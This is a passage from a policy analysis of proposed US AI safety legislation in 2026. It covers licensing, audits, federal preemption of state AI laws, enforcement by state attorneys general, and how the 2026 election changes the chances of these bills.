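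A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only after showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be slower than an order from the commerce secretary, and an administration hostile to AI limits would never ask a judge for a block. However, if the judge's order had no expiry date, a later administration would have to go back to court to lift it, so the block might last longer than one the secretary had ordered. Safety advocates objected that auditors would need no licence and that the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress.

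Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest by banning superintelligence. A flat ban has the right default outcome, but somebody has to decide which models it covers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill already defines superintelligence, for the purpose of studying it, as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition also covers AI that developers can "easily" modify to do all three. If a ban used that definition, a president's appointees could keep finding that the latest model fell just short.

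### Who would run the schemes and enforce them

The president can dismiss the energy and commerce secretaries at will, and the FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, courts might have struck down such protection anyway. Bullock accepted that the June draft would work only if the Commerce Department did a decent job, and noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock still thought an improved version was worth passing, because expertise takes years to build and a later administration might want to use it.

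A president can also take control of an agency without firing anyone. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The June draft would make the centre a regulator and authorise $100 million a year for it. Congress would still have to provide the money, and a bigger budget would not stop such requests.

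State attorneys general are the FRONTIER Act's best protection against a president who will not enforce it. They could seek up to $1 million a day from developers that broke the reporting or audit rules, and ask a judge to order compliance. But they must first opt in under rules that the under secretary "may" write, so an under secretary who wrote none could argue that no state had the right to sue. A federal lawsuit would also pause any state lawsuit over the same violations. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding result, so a US attorney general who favored a developer could sue it, settle for very little and probably end the state's claim too.

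Congress could remove both weaknesses by letting states opt in with a letter and by limiting the freeze to six months. The bill gives competitors no right to sue, and only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that one of Democratic Senator Mark Warner's July bills would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. That would turn the White House's voluntary testing framework into a legal duty that no president could revoke. But the agency could not block a release or order a developer to fix anything, and a president could defeat the bill's purpose by telling it not to test thoroughly.

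### State law as a backstop

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. A president cannot repeal these laws or dismiss the officials who enforce them. In December 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws he opposed, but that effort had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

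State laws can therefore keep some duties in force when the federal government loses interest. One state can be enough, because a safety plan that California forces a company to publish is public everywhere. But these laws don't limit how much compute a developer may use, so they could not replace the licence statute. Bullock also doubts that states can supervise the industry closely. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the law sets only vague standards, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient.

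Congress can remove this backstop with a single clause. The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters offered to cut that to five before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Despite that margin, a Democrat had backed a narrower version less than a year later, and by September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

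The June draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock found no earlier federal override with that phrase, so it is unclear how judges would read it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state chatbot law that requires companies to change how they train a model. Such a law might count as a rule about development, which the draft would override, or a rule about use, which states could still make. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan so far but judged it harmful on balance because of this clause. He would have accepted an override limited to the subjects the federal law covered.

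The FRONTIER Act moves towards that position by naming three subjects: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws to AI companies and decide what their own agencies buy. They could probably also refuse planning permission for data centres under rules that apply to every industry. But the audit category also covers state approvals that developers need before training, so a state probably could not pass its own version of the licence statute.

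The three-year limit has also gone. If Congress had passed the June draft in early 2027, states would have regained their powers in early 2030 without a vote. Under the FRONTIER Act they would need a new Act of Congress, and 41 senators or the president could stop it. The obstacles that would protect a limit on AI would then protect the ban on state limits. The worst outcome would be a federal administration that licensed no auditors while federal law stopped California from requiring any. A condition on the override could prevent that:

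"This section overrides state law only while a licensed auditor has published an assessment of every very large developer within the past year."

A judge could check this from public records, without relying on a finding by the president. Developers that preferred one federal rule to many state ones would also have a reason to keep the federal system working.

### Who wants what

Safety and consumer groups want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders for this in a letter of 16 September. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards written by the government rather than the companies. The FRONTIER Act would meet the request for audits and part of the request for standards, but not the request to let states exceed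 the federal minimum.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it feared would expose trade secrets, ArcaMax reported. Administration officials wanted to override state laws to help innovation, but some conservatives want to keep state powers. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called an override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A bill with an override could therefore lose votes on the right, but industry might not support a bill without one.

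### What the 2026 election changed

Before the election, the bills were stuck. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that week that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

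On 29 September Warner tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection defeats such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). One of Warner's July bills (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan to test models before release. Under *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss the board's members at will if it had real power over companies.

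From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and can choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer decide which AI bills his committee considers. They can also bring a bill to the floor without unanimous consent, though they will need four Republicans to end debate. Hawley's work with Blumenthal suggests that they could find some. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, because any that have not become law expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January.

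The election did not give supporters of AI limits the votes to overcome a veto. That takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, and Democrats will still be 11 senators short. Until January 2029, an AI law will need either the president's signature or very broad Republican support. Supporters could attach it to a bill he wants, as the sponsors of the chip-export measures are doing with the defence bill.

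He would probably insist that any AI safety bill he signed override state laws. Supporters should be willing to accept a temporary override in exchange for permanent federal duties. They should not accept a permanent override if the next commerce secretary could choose not to apply the duties they got in return. If they accepted a permanent override in 2027 and regretted it after the 2028 election, they would need 60 senators to restore the states' powers.
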